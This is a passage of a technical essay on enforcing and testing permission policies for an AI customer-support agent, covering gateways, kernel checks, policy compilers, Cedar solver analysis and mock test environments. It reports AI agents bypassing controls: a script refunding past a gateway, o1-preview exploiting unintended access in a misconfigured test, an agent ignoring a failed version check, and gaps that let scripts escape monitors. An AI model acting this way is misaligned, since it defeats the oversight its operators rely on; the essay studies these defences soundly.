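Suppose the support agent has a shell and can read the file that holds the payment provider's key. It can then write a five-line script that refunds $350 directly, bypassing the gateway's rule. To prevent this, the compiler has to keep the key out of the agent's container and let the container connect only to the gateway. Either measure would stop this script, but the network rule would also block the use of any key that someone later leaves where the agent can read it.

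The order rule is split in a similar way. The cloud role gives the gateway, but not the agent, access to the orders table, and the gateway checks that the order and the ticket belong to the same customer. The email rule is harder to enforce. A network rule can block direct connections to outside servers, but ordinary email leaves through the shop's own mail server whoever the recipient is, so the gateway has to check the recipient's address as well as the contents.

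### Interception points in the agent's loop

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open specification still in beta, puts the argument checks in the host, the program that runs the agent's loop, rather than in a separate gateway. It defines eight interception points: when the agent starts and shuts down, when user input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and before the agent returns its final output. At each point the host passes a snapshot of the context to a policy engine, which returns allow, warn, deny or escalate.

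The $200 limit belongs in the check before a tool call, when the policy receives the tool's name and arguments. After an order lookup, the host could mark the conversation as containing customer data, and the check before the next email could use that mark. ACS keeps no memory between checks, so earlier calls, approvals and labels affect a check only if the host includes them in the snapshot. If the shop's host leaves out the first $150 refund, the second will pass even if the limit on the total is written correctly.

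ACS also specifies that if a policy or classifier doesn't return an answer, the system fails closed and blocks the action. This favors safety over completeness, since a crashed classifier would block every email it was supposed to check.

In Microsoft's example, one Rego policy prohibits an email agent from writing to outside recipients. Hosts in Python and Node return the same verdict because both load the same core, so a company can change agent frameworks without rewriting its rules. But all eight points lie inside the agent's loop, so if the policy allows a shell command that starts a script, ACS does not check what the script does next.

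Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, address this gap by compiling rules into small programs that the Linux kernel runs whenever a process starts, touches a file or uses the network. One of their rules is:

```
kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0
```

ActPlane stops any attempt to commit code before the tests have passed, including a commit buried in a script that the agent wrote earlier. On a benchmark built from real project rules, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as four alternatives and added 1.9 percent to the running time of agent workloads. One of the alternatives also worked in the kernel but returned no explanations, so ActPlane's explanations to the agent probably account for part of the gain.

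Kernel checks also have gaps. A rule that matches the command `git` misses a custom Git client, although the client's file and network operations remain visible, and ActPlane does not inspect file contents. Zheng and colleagues also classified 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 software projects by the information needed to enforce them. They found that 29 percent required a single system event, 16 percent required a history of events, and 38 percent depended on file contents. Another 17 percent concerned only reasoning, communication or style. At most 45 percent could therefore compile to ActPlane's kernel checks. A support agent's rules would divide differently, since coding instructions include many preferences about how code should look.

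The bindings can take a lot of work. In the same study, 74 percent of the rules with effects that a system could observe depended on something outside their own text, such as which command "the full test suite" refers to. ActPlane lets the agent fill in these details because the agent has already read the project. An agent that writes its own restrictions may write weak ones, so ActPlane lets it add to the rules that were in place before it started but not loosen them.

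### Linux users, Nix and delegation

Linux runs every process as some user, and every file has separate rights for its owner, its group and everyone else. Nix is a language for declaring software and settings, and NixOS is a version of Linux that builds the whole system from Nix files. A developer could declare the support agent as a user:

```
users.groups.support-agent = {};
users.groups.order-readers = {};
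users.users.support-agent = {
  isSystemUser = true;
  group = "support-agent";
  extraGroups = [ "order-readers" ];
};
```

If the orders are stored as files, the agent can now read every order that the group `order-readers` can read. Linux does not track which tickets are open, so a compiler must either grant too much access or create a separate folder for each ticket.

Stapelberg (2026), in *Coding Agent VMs on NixOS with microvm.nix*, uses Nix to declare a virtual machine for each of his coding projects. The machine contains the project's workspace, the host's installed software and a few other shared folders, but none of his personal files, and he runs the agent in it without permission prompts. He restricts the network much less, disabling the virtual machine's firewall and having the host forward the machine's outgoing connections to the internet. A hijacked agent could send the workspace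 anywhere, so he plans to keep no private data there. The shop can't do the same, because its agent needs customer data.

Stapelberg also has Claude write the definitions of new machines, and reports that it has always got them right. The last step in his instructions to Claude is to check that the configuration builds, which would not catch an unnecessary shared folder.

In a short post, *are SOTA configuration languages sufficient for AI proliferation?*, Quinn Dougherty proposes treating the agent as a restricted Linux user and the human who delegates to it as a more powerful one, with both declared in Nix. He attributes his motivating case to GPT-4o, but OpenAI's 2024 *o1 system card* attributes it to an early version of o1-preview. A misconfigured test environment gave the model unintended access, which it used to complete its task. In a later case OpenAI describes, testers told the models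 that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access anyway.

Dougherty guesses that the error in the first case was in a shell script or in `compose.yaml`, a file that declares how to run a set of containers. If it was in `compose.yaml`, the settings were declarative but still wrong. Nix would make a bad setting easier to find and reproduce, but someone would still have to compare it with a policy.

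Dougherty's harder question is what happens when agents delegate to other agents. Linux does not record who delegated what to whom, and its groups can't inherit from other groups, although a user can belong to many. He is 80 percent confident one could build a graph-based permission language on top of users and groups, but suspects it might be messier than starting afresh.

For a fixed tree of agents, his guess looks right. The compiler can keep each sub-agent within its parent's rights by working from the top down:

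```
groups(child) = requested(child) ∩ groups(parent)
```

If the support agent belongs to `order-readers` and `refund-issuers`, and asks for a sub-agent with `order-readers` and `mail-senders`, the sub-agent gets only `order-readers`. The result is a flat list of memberships that Linux can apply.

This becomes difficult when the tree changes during a task. Each new sub-agent needs a new Linux user, and creating one takes administrator rights. If the support agent loses a group, its sub-agents keep theirs until the compiler runs again, and even then a running Linux process keeps the groups it started with. ActPlane handles this better because it attaches rules to a process and everything that process starts, so a sub-agent on the same machine inherits its parent's restrictions. A sub-agent on another machine would need some other link to its parent. Existing configuration languages can probably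 express who delegates to whom, but the Linux user model they compile to is the weaker part.

### Agents defined in Terraform

Terraform is a widely used tool for declaring cloud infrastructure in files. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) presents a platform that extends it to agents. An Agyn definition contains the agent's model, prompt, tool servers, storage, secrets and network identity, so colleagues can review a change to any of them before it takes effect. When an operator runs `terraform apply`, the platform stores the new definition and uses it for the instances it starts afterwards. Each conversation has its own instance. Agyn shuts the instance down after five idle minutes by default, and recreates it with its files intact when the next message arrives.

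Agyn puts each secret only into the container that needs it, usually the one that runs a tool server, and never into the agent's own. For the shop, this would keep the payment key in the refund tool's container, where the agent's scripts cannot reach it. Every agent also receives a cryptographic identity when it starts, and network policies limit that identity to the services the agent needs. A separate layer stores a graph of relationships, such as who owns an agent or takes part in a conversation. This resembles what Dougherty had in mind, but it governs who may configure or talk to an agent, not the size of a refund.

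The $200 limit would have to be enforced in the refund tool or in a gateway. Benkovich and Valkov, who work for the company behind Agyn, list hard spending caps and wider coverage of the relationship-based rules among the features Agyn lacks. Their evaluation compares Agyn's features with those of four other platforms and includes no attacks, so it is evidence of what the settings can express but not of how well they withstand attacks.

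NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Open-Source Runtime for Declarative Security Policy Enforcement* (2026) promotes NemoClaw, in which a single YAML file controls outbound connections, sandboxing, file access and the choice of model service. A security team can review this file without understanding the code. NVIDIA overstates the file's coverage by claiming that it includes all security-relevant behaviour. None of the four areas includes the arguments of a tool call, and a $5,000 refund through a permitted connection is relevant to the shop's security.

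### One definition for several tools

People who use several coding agents face the compiler's problem on a small scale, since each agent has its own permissions format. In *quickie*, the blogger nlsmdn keeps one list of allowed and forbidden shell commands and generates settings for four agents from it, because the separate settings files had soon stopped matching.

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, describes a more elaborate version, Rel(AI)Build, which compiles one definition into the formats of seven coding tools. Each agent belongs to one of five tiers, from read-only to unrestricted, and the compiler rejects any definition that exceeds the permissions of the agent's tier. In a test, it rejected all 15 deliberately over-privileged definitions.

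Madatha also gives a semi-formal argument that compilation preserves permissions. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The compiler neither adds nor removes tools or file paths.
2. It checks the definition against its tier before writing any output.
3. Each target's own parser recovers the same tools and paths from the output as the original definition contained.

The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and it is the assumption that most needs testing. Madatha compiled 237 definitions for all seven tools without a formatting error, but that shows only that the files are well formed. The paper leaves testing the assumption to future work, though it estimates that checking one target would take a day.

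Even if all three assumptions hold, the argument covers only the permissions the target reads, while safety depends on what it enforces. According to Madatha, Claude Code rejects calls to tools outside the declared list, while Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro do little or nothing at runtime to enforce an agent definition's permissions. They may have other protections, such as a sandbox, and these products change quickly. But if a target ignores the declared list, the compiler has in effect allowed too much, with no error message. It would be better for the compiler to refuse such a target, or at least to warn the developer. Kubernetes has the same problem. It accepts a network rule like the shop's even if the cluster's networking software doesn't support such rules, and every connection then stays open.

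*From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that turns one source file into settings for targets at different levels, including agent frameworks, gates for tool calls and Kubernetes network rules. Before producing any output, the compiler checks five things: every input leads to a decision, no two branches conflict, no branch is unreachable, every name refers to something that exists, and all the output files carry the same hash, a short fingerprint of the source. It also compares the output files with one another. If the shop's agent had a refund tool but no network rule that let it reach the refund service, compilation would fail. This catches a common omission that is easy to miss when different teams write the two settings. However, the five checks do not compare the requests that a finished target allows with the policy's permit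 set.

Many conditions in this language are scores from classifiers, such as the probability that a message contains personal data. Chen and colleagues state that their guarantees cover the decision given the scores, not the scores themselves. If a classifier assigned high confidence to a wrong label for an email's contents, the error would pass through every correctly compiled target. The check for conflicting branches is also inexact for classifiers.

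Chen and colleagues leave four of the language's constructs for later work. These do not map cleanly onto either of the two agent frameworks they tried. Only the original target, which chooses a model for each request, is in production.

### When someone edits the live settings

Suppose a customer complains about a damaged $450 order, and the engineer on duty raises the gateway's live refund limit to $500. The policy file still sets the limit at $200, and tests of the policy still pass, but the agent can now refund up to $500. The next compilation will restore the old limit, which may surprise support staff who have come to rely on the new one. This difference between declared and live settings is called configuration drift.

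Terraform compares the declared settings with the live ones before it changes anything, so it would list the raised limit if it manages that setting. It can miss a firewall exception that somebody created separately. In NixOS, users that an administrator adds by hand survive a rebuild unless the configuration sets `users.mutableUsers` to false. Stapelberg's virtual machines avoid most drift because everything except the shared folders and one small disk starts afresh each time.

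A company can also check the edits themselves. *Towards an Agent Operating System* describes Gatekeeper, which applies Rego policies at the Kubernetes interface and rejects a non-compliant resource before Kubernetes creates it. A firewall exception that an engineer adds by hand through that interface must satisfy the same rules as one from the compiler.

A hash can reveal changes only to the file it covers. Rel(AI)Build will not install a definition whose contents no longer match its hash, and it puts a cryptographic stamp on the list of installed definitions. The stamp covers the original definition but not the seven generated files, so it remains valid if somebody edits the generated file for one tool. By default, any process running as the same user, which often includes a coding agent with a shell, can also read the key and forge the stamp.

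Rel(AI)Build measures drift in prompts by word overlap, which is the number of distinct words the old and new versions share divided by the number that occur in either. Adding one new word to a prompt of 100 distinct words gives 100/101, or 0.99, well above the 0.80 threshold for low risk. Yet the new word could be the name of a forbidden tool. An exact comparison would catch it, but it would also flag harmless edits.

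Copied settings also drift apart, because a correction to one copy doesn't reach the others. Madatha reports that 10.1 percent of the configuration files in a sample of public GitHub projects were exact duplicates across independent projects, and takes this as evidence about agent configurations. But about four-fifths of the files in that count were ordinary build workflows, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people copy agent permissions.

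Chen and colleagues' compiler puts a shared hash in its output, which can show that the gateway and the firewall come from different versions of the policy. The hash won't reveal the Saturday edit if the engineer changes the limit and leaves the hash alone. To find that edit, the shop has to read back the live settings and compare them with a fresh compilation. It should do this before each round of tests and store the settings with the results, since Friday's test of the gateway with a $200 limit doesn't show how it will behave on Sunday, when the limit is $500.

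## Checking the policy's answers without running the agent

Suppose the shop's developer means to cap refunds at $200 but types an extra zero, so the refund permit reads `context.amount <= 2000`. The policy passes the type checker, and the compiler copies the wrong number into the gateway's settings. With request simulation, she may notice the error before any agent runs.

Whether she finds the extra zero depends on which requests she checks. She can write them by hand, take them from a log, or have a solver search all requests the schema allows.

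### Requests written by hand

A test consists of a request and the answer the developer expects. She writes three for refunds on the open ticket's order:

| Refund requested | Expected answer | Policy's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Allow | Allow |
| $150 | Allow | Allow |
| $5,000 | Deny | Deny |

All three tests pass, although the policy gives the wrong answer for each of the 1,800 whole-dollar amounts from $201 to $2,000. Tests at $200 and $201 would have exposed the mistake, and testing on both sides of every limit is a good habit. Thorough testing is harder when a rule combines several conditions. The email rule depends on two yes-or-no facts, so four tests cover it, but a rule with ten such facts has 1,024 combinations.

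Sample requests can reveal faults that an analysis of the policy file can't. If the gateway can answer a test request without forwarding it, engineers can also run the same tests on the finished system, where they can reveal a compiler bug or a limit that someone raised by hand. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), argues in *Introducing Cedar Analysis* that sample requests catch only obvious mistakes, which slightly understates their value.

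### AWS's policy simulator

The shop's gateway reads the orders table through a cloud role that should allow reading but not deleting. If the table is on AWS, the developer can test the role with the IAM policy simulator. IAM (Identity and Access Management) is the AWS system that decides whether an identity may perform an operation.

AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* describes the simulator's two modes. In principal mode, the developer picks an existing user, group or role, and the simulator loads its policies. In custom mode, she pastes in a draft policy. She then selects actions, such as reading and deleting entries, and resources, such as the orders table. The simulator evaluates each action on each resource without sending a request to the service.

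The simulator reports each action as allowed, explicitly denied because a statement forbids it, or implicitly denied because no statement allows it. It usually identifies the statement that decided the result, and the developer can exclude a policy and try again. AWS's *How to simulate policies* describes an identity that can't delete roles because of a permissions boundary, a cap on what its other policies can grant. When the developer excludes the boundary and adds a policy that allows deletion, the result changes to allowed, which confirms that the boundary was blocking the action.

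Many IAM policies also depend on conditions such as the caller's network address or whether the user logged in with a second factor. The simulator fills in some facts about the identity and its organization, and the tester supplies the rest. If she omits a value, the simulation still runs and returns an implicit denial. The API lists the missing values, but a hurried tester could still misread the result. For example, a policy might let a role delete orders when the request comes from the office network. If she tests deletion without entering an address, she gets the denial she hoped for only because the simulator had no address to compare.

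AWS warns that the simulator's results can differ from the live environment and advises developers to check the policies there afterwards. The simulator uses no context values from production and doesn't support resource control policies, which an organization uses to limit access to its resources. Results may also differ when one role takes on another, when a private network connection has its own policy, or when several policies apply to one resource. The simulator can't simulate a resource's own policy for a role, which matters here because software on AWS usually runs under a role. It returns the decision for the organization's own restrictions but doesn't show the statement behind it.

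The simulator would not find the mistyped refund limit, because that limit is in the gateway's Cedar policy and not in the role.

### Replaying old requests

Google Cloud's simulator takes its requests from access logs. The developer proposes a change to an allow policy, which lists who holds which roles on a resource. According to Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies*, the simulator then does the following:

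1. It retrieves the access attempts of the last 90 days.
2. It evaluates each attempt under the current policy.
3. It evaluates each attempt again under the proposed policy.
4. It reports the attempts whose results differ.

The attempts already have results from when they were made, but the policy may have changed since then. Evaluating them again under the current policy keeps the effects of that change out of the report.

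The report classifies each difference as access revoked or gained, access potentially revoked or gained, or unknown. In the sample output in Google Cloud's *Test role changes with Policy Simulator*, a user would lose the permission to update a project and might lose two others. The simulator can't determine whether the user would lose those two because the person running it lacks permission to see some group memberships and higher-level policies. The output also lists eight permissions, mostly for stored files, that the simulator could not simulate.

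Google Cloud's Policy Simulator doesn't support conditions, so a role that applies only under certain circumstances produces an unknown result. It covers a short list of resource types, and other kinds of policy, such as deny policies, have their own simulators. According to the overview, a simulation fails if the project or organization has more than 5,000 access logs from the past 90 days, but the reference for the command-line version, *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access*, describes a replay of the most recent 1,000. Even a limit of 5,000 allows only about 55 logs a day, which a busy agent could exceed in an hour.

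The simulator also misses some losses of access through downscoped credentials, which are short-lived and carry only part of the issuer's access to stored files. If a developer removes the issuer's role, everyone using such a credential also loses access, but the simulator doesn't report it. This is unfortunate because it makes sense to give agents short-lived, narrow credentials.

Google Cloud presents the tool mainly as a way to check that nobody loses access they need, and replay suits that purpose. It is much worse at finding excess permissions, because a permission that nobody has tried to use does not appear in the logs. The shop could replay its gateway's log of refund requests under the mistyped policy, but this would expose the error only if the agent had already requested an amount between $201 and $2,000. For example, if the gateway had refused a request for $350, the replay would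 show that the request now succeeds.

A new agent has no log to replay. For an older agent, replay can show which individual answers change but not what the agent would do next, because its later requests depended on the earlier answers. For example, after the gateway refused $350, the agent may have issued $200 and passed the ticket to a manager. Under a policy that allows $350, it would probably have done neither, so the rest of the log would no longer apply.

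### Checking the order of calls in a recorded run

A log also contains the sequence of the agent's calls, which matters for rules such as "look up an order before refunding it". *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks whole runs against such rules. It takes the rules mainly from skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that companies publish for agents.

VIGIL first turns a run into a trace, an ordered list of events with each call's action, arguments, status and shortened output. Reading a file becomes the same kind of event whichever command the agent used. A language model then translates the skill's written rules into a small formal language, using only actions, argument names and values that occur in the trace. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver checks the result. The solver takes a formula whose unknowns may include numbers and text, and either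 finds values that make the formula true or shows that none exist.

The lookup rule would become:

```
for every refund e, there is an earlier lookup f
with f.order = e.order
```

Suppose the agent looks up order 1042 and then refunds order 1043. The trace contradicts the rule, so the solver reports that the two together are unsatisfiable and identifies the refund as the event at fault. VIGIL's language can compare values between events but can't add them up, so it can't express a limit on the total refunded per order.

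On 152 recorded runs, 72 with violations and 80 without, VIGIL found 69 violations and raised 8 false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, which judged the same traces directly, found 48 violations and raised 5 false alarms. Two monitors that judge each call as the agent makes it found 34 and 40 violations. Li and colleagues did not compare VIGIL with FORGE, which would have been a closer comparison because it also tracks dependencies between events.

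One of the missed violations was inside a script called `secure_archive.py`, which wrote an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file without the integrity check that the policy required between the two steps. The trace contained only the call that started the script, so VIGIL missed the violation. One false alarm came from a translation error. The language model dropped the word "bulk" from a rule restricting bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL flagged the rescheduling of a single event.

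Li and colleagues also examined 216 runs with published skills. They ran the agents in containers and replaced external commands with stubs that logged each call without carrying it out. VIGIL could then identify the calls it would have blocked, and the agents could not deploy or delete anything real. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and Li and colleagues confirmed 34 as violations. The alerts alone can't show how many violations VIGIL missed.

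In one of these runs, a skill from the data company Databricks required the agent to stop if its command-line tool was missing or older than version 0.292.0. The agent's version check returned something that didn't match, and the agent ran Databricks commands anyway. A stub may have produced that result, so the run is better evidence of how the agent handles a failed check than of how often the check fails in practice. In another case, an agent kept resubmitting GPU jobs after failures without breaking any rule in its NVIDIA skill, because the skill set no limit on retries. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

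### Turning the policy into a formula

VIGIL's solver works with facts that the trace has already fixed. To cover requests that nobody has written or logged, a solver has to treat the request itself as an unknown. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that translates Cedar policies into formulas in which the request is a variable.

The compiler turns each part of a request into an unknown of the type that the schema declares. The refund amount becomes any 64-bit whole number, and `hasCustomerData` becomes true or false. The data about orders is unknown too. The `customer` attribute becomes a function that may assign any customer to any order, so the solver searches all possible shop databases and not only today's. With `c` for the order's customer, `t` for the ticket's customer and `a` for the amount, the mistyped refund permit becomes:

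```
P:   c = t  and  a <= 2000
```

For a whole policy, the formula requires at least one permit to be true and every forbid to be untrue, which matches the definition of the permit set. The developer can then put three kinds of question to the solver about a policy P and another policy Q:

| Question | Formula for the solver | Meaning of "no solution" |
|---|---|---|
| Emptiness: does P allow anything? | P | P denies every request |
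| Inclusion: does Q allow everything that P allows? | P and not Q | P stays within Q |
| Equivalence: do P and Q allow the same requests? | (P and not Q) or (Q and not P) | P and Q have the same permit set |

Any solution the solver finds is a concrete request. To check whether two policies are equivalent, the solver looks for a request and a set of data for which only one of them allows the request (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*).

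### Finding the extra zero

The developer writes the intended limit as a separate policy C, called a ceiling, and checks whether P stays within it:

```
C:            c = t  and  a <= 200

P and not C:  (c = t and a <= 2000) and not (c = t and a <= 200)
           =  c = t  and  200 < a <= 2000
```

The solver returns one solution to this formula, such as a $201 refund on order 1042 for the customer who placed it. It could also return $1,999, since it doesn't look for the smallest solution. The developer sees that the policy should have refused this request and removes the extra zero from the limit. The formula then requires an amount above 200 and no greater than 200. The solver finds that no such amount exists, so the corrected policy allows no single refund above $200, regardless of the order or what is in the database.

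The corrected policy still allows a refund of minus $500, and so does the ceiling, because minus 500 is less than 200. The check can find this mistake only if the ceiling requires `0 < a <= 200`. A policy that refuses every request stays within any ceiling, so the developer needs a second check that the policy allows every refund from $1 to $200 on the right customer's order.

A solver can find requests that few testers would think of. Suppose the developer permits all refunds and then forbids those where `resource.refunded + context.amount > 200`. The agent requests a refund of $9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest number Cedar can store, on an order with $100 already refunded. The addition overflows and produces an error, so Cedar skips the forbid statement and the permit allows the refund, though the payment provider would surely reject it.

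Cutler and colleagues prove that the translation is sound and complete, meaning that the solver reports a difference between two policies exactly when one exists. Groups made this difficult. Cedar allows a team to belong to another team, but it doesn't allow circular membership. Without that restriction, the solver could place team A in team B and team B in team A, and return a counterexample that could never occur. A general rule against such circles would make the problem undecidable, meaning that no method could settle every case. The compiler therefore rules them out only for the entities that the policy's expressions refer to, which is enough for soundness and completeness.

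The first proofs of the compiler's correctness were on paper, but AWS has since proved it correct in Lean, the proof assistant that Agenra also uses. The checks are fast enough for a developer to repeat after every edit. On three example applications, Cutler and colleagues measured typical times of about 45 to 135 milliseconds for translation and solving together.

If nobody has written a ceiling, the old version of the policy can serve as a reference. AWS's Cedar Analysis tool compares the two versions. For each kind of request, it classifies the new one as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. If the shop's previous version had contained the right limit, the tool would have classified the new one as more permissive for refunds. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing app lets owners view all their photos and lets everyone view public ones. A developer splits the rule into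 smaller statements and adds a general ban on viewing private photos. The tool classifies the new version as less permissive because the ban also stops owners from viewing their own private photos.

The tool can also find faults within a single version of the policy, such as a permit that can never apply because its conditions contradict each other, or one that has no effect because a forbid always overrides it. This kind of check would not find the mistyped limit, which causes neither fault.

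These proofs apply to the Cedar text and to whatever enforces that text directly. If the shop compiles its policy to Rego for the gateway, it needs another way to check the compiled Rego. Cutler and colleagues expect a similar analyser for Rego to be difficult to build, because Rego is based on Datalog, and no method can decide in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. The proofs also don't check whether inputs such as `hasCustomerData` are accurate.

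### AutoCedar

If the developer types 2,000 in the ceiling as well, the inclusion check passes. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, try to make the reference itself more reliable. Their system starts from requirements in English and builds the reference before it writes the policy. The reference has ceilings, which limit what the policy may allow, and floors, which contain requests that the policy must allow. If L is the set of requests in at least one floor and U the set of requests within every ceiling, the policy's permit set P must satisfy:

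```
L ⊆ P ⊆ U
```

AutoCedar reaches such a policy in five steps:

1. A language model proposes the schema in small pieces, and a reviewer approves or rejects each one. The reviewer can be a person or another model.
2. The model maps each sentence of the requirements to the requests it affects. A sentence can add a new way to get access, add a condition to an existing way, or restrict every way.
3. The model writes each condition as a short piece of Cedar, and the reviewer sees it in plain English next to its source sentence.
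4. An ordinary program combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings.
5. The model writes the policy, and the solver checks it against each floor and ceiling. If a check fails, AutoCedar tells the model whether to tighten or loosen the policy and gives it the counterexample. The model can't change the floors or ceilings.

In the paper's example, a musician shares an album with her band and her producer, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from the finished policy, the solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and AutoCedar output a message to tighten the policy.

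The same example shows why the schema needs its own review. If the schema records "band member" only as a role, members of any band can download the album, and no later check can find the mistake because every later check uses the same schema. In AutoCedar's run, the model instead linked each album to a particular band and each band to its members.

Vatsa and colleagues first tested the fifth step alone, on 221 tasks that came with a schema and with reference policies for the checks. With both GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, AutoCedar produced a policy that passed the checks on every task. On a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 84 when it saw the reference once and had a single attempt, on 94 when it could retry with the tools' raw error reports, and on all 100 with AutoCedar's messages.

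A harder test used 200 requirements in English, each with a correct policy that the system could not see. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one in 178 cases. GPT-6-Luna, the model AutoCedar used, matched the correct policy in 132 cases when it wrote the policy directly. Three of AutoCedar's runs did not finish. In the remaining 19 cases, the policy passed all its checks but was wrong because the floors or ceilings were wrong. In 17 of those 19, a floor required the policy to allow requests that the correct policy denies, so AutoCedar verified a policy that granted too much.

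Vatsa and colleagues also took 316 requests from existing requirements documents for a course registration system, a conference management system and a healthcare application. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of these requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 correctly. Most of that gap came from the healthcare application, where direct generation got only 51 of 189 right.

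The figure of 178 out of 200 is probably optimistic for real use. A language model wrote the English requirements from structured specifications, which made them clearer than most real documents. Vatsa and colleagues also haven't yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers, although the method depends on their careful approval. A reviewer who sees "at most $2,000" beside the sentence "refund up to $200 per order" has a good chance of noticing the difference, but may miss it after approving fifty other conditions that afternoon.

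A solver can't check whether $200 was the right limit, so someone who knows the business has to. Perhaps the limit should be $250 because the shop's bestseller is a $240 coffee machine that often arrives broken. The requirement, the ceiling and the policy would all agree on $200, but the agent would refuse full refunds for the shop's most common complaint.

### Requests the agent will actually make

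An agent can do damage even when the refund limit is right. Suppose it gives $200 to everyone who complains about a late parcel. Each refund is in the permit set, and a thousand of them cost the shop $200,000. The solver has established that no single refund exceeds $200, but its formula doesn't cover how the agent chooses among permitted refunds.

In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted because nobody can predict or guarantee its decisions in advance. That is a good reason to check the policy against every possible request, but developers have to run the agent to see which requests it makes and which permissions it lacks.

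## Running the agent in a mock environment under the policy

A behavioural simulation of the support agent has five parts:

1. Mock tools with state. After the agent refunds $150 on order 1042, the next lookup of that order has to show the refund. A tool that always returned the same canned order would hide a double payment.
2. Simulated users. Usually a language model plays the customer from a short brief. Maria's $350 lamp arrived cracked, she wants all her money back, and she gets angry if the agent offers less.
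3. Tasks, each with a starting state for the shop and a definition of success.
4. The real enforcement point, with the policy and settings it will have in production.
5. A judge that decides whether the agent did its work and whether it broke a rule. The judge can be a program that inspects the mock database, a language model that reads the log, or a person.

The enforcement point is the one part that should not be a mock, because testing a simplified gateway gives evidence only about that gateway. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) presents Boundary-Bench, which runs coding agents under restrictions that Linux itself enforces. Before each run, a script attempts every forbidden operation, tries to get around the blocks (through a child process, for instance), and confirms that permitted operations still work. If a required check fails, the researchers discard the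 sandbox and start a new one.

The shop could use a script that requests a $201 refund, which must fail, and a $50 refund, which must succeed. Without the $50 request, a run with no violations might only mean that the gateway had crashed and was refusing everything.

### Three ways to build the mock shop

The quickest way is to have a language model simulate the tools as well as the customer. When the agent requests a refund, a second model reads the tool's description and the calls so far, then writes a plausible result without running any refund code. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools this way. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that ToolEmu's 144 test cases contain harmless but incomplete instructions. An adversarial version of the emulator sets up situations in which a careless agent is likely to do damage.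 For the shop, an example might be the instruction "sort out Maria's refund" when two customers are called Maria.

According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a ToolEmu evaluation took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for a real sandbox. Human reviewers confirmed that 68.8 percent of the failures ToolEmu flagged were real-world risks. The survey calls the other 31.2 percent a false positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false, so it doesn't measure how many harmless runs would set off an alarm.

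ToolEmu's results are too old to be strong evidence about current agents, but its method has spread. *CM2* (2026) describes emulation by language models as the dominant approach in training agents to use tools, and cites a model with 1.5 billion parameters that simulates more than 20,000 tools. For testing permissions, the method's weak point is memory. If the emulator loses track of an earlier refund, the agent sees an order with no refund and may issue a second one, even though the real shop's records would have shown the first.

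A coded replica avoids this by keeping its data in a program or database. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) automatically builds the replica's tools from a list of the roles a scenario needs, such as a way to look things up, a safe action and a risky one that crosses a boundary. The tools update a state in memory and never contact a real service. *Agent-Diff* (2026) represents each service, such as Slack or Box, as a database with one table for each kind of object. After a run, it lists the rows the agent added, deleted or changed and compares them with the expected changes. For Maria's ticket, the expected change might be one refund of $200 on her order. The comparison would also show an unexpected row in the outbox, even if the agent's closing message didn't mention an email.

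*Agent-Diff* leaves out side effects that the agent can't see, such as notifications. That is reasonable for judging whether the agent finished its task, but a permissions test needs to include some of these effects. For example, if the shop's system emails a receipt for every refund, that email also carries customer data.

StrongDM, a company that makes access-control software, built replicas of Slack, Jira, three Google services and the identity service Okta. According to *Digital Twin Universe*, the company's engineers build each replica from the service's interface and known edge cases, then compare it with the live service until they stop finding differences. They can run thousands of scenarios an hour on the replicas without hitting usage limits, and can test failures that would be dangerous to cause on the live service.

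Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, adds that the software under test managed users' permissions across connected services. Coding agents wrote the replicas from public documentation. The replicas' creator, Jay Taylor, aimed to make them work with each service's popular client libraries, so a library written for the real Slack should also work with the copy. This is a sensible test, but it covers only the calls those libraries make. Virtue AI advertises more than 50 simulated services, including PayPal and Gmail, in Help Net Security's *Virtue AI brings continuous stress testing to enterprise AI agents*. Neither company reports how many differences from the real services it found or missed.

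The third option is to run the real software with invented data. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) does this with isolated instances of the business systems ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. An isolated copy has the product's own permission checks and error messages, but a company can make one only if it can install the software or the vendor offers a sandbox. The paper also records which tools the agent could actually call, rather than relying on the documentation. A permissions test needs the same list, since an undocumented tool may have no rule in the policy.

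The shop would probably combine the methods. It can copy its own order system, but it needs a coded replica of the payment provider. A language model can play the customers. Emulated tools are most useful earlier, before anyone has built the real ones, when the developer wants to know which tools an agent will try to use.

### Deriving test scenarios from the rules

A tester who makes up tickets tends to think of the cases she had in mind when she wrote the policy. She can be more systematic by taking each rule and working out how an agent could break it. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) distinguishes between using a forbidden tool, using a tool when a condition isn't met, and using a tool on an unauthorized resource. Every violation in its test set involves a permitted tool, so a guard can't score well just by recognising dangerous tool names. Equivalent violations in the shop are a $350 refund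 and a lookup of a stranger's order.

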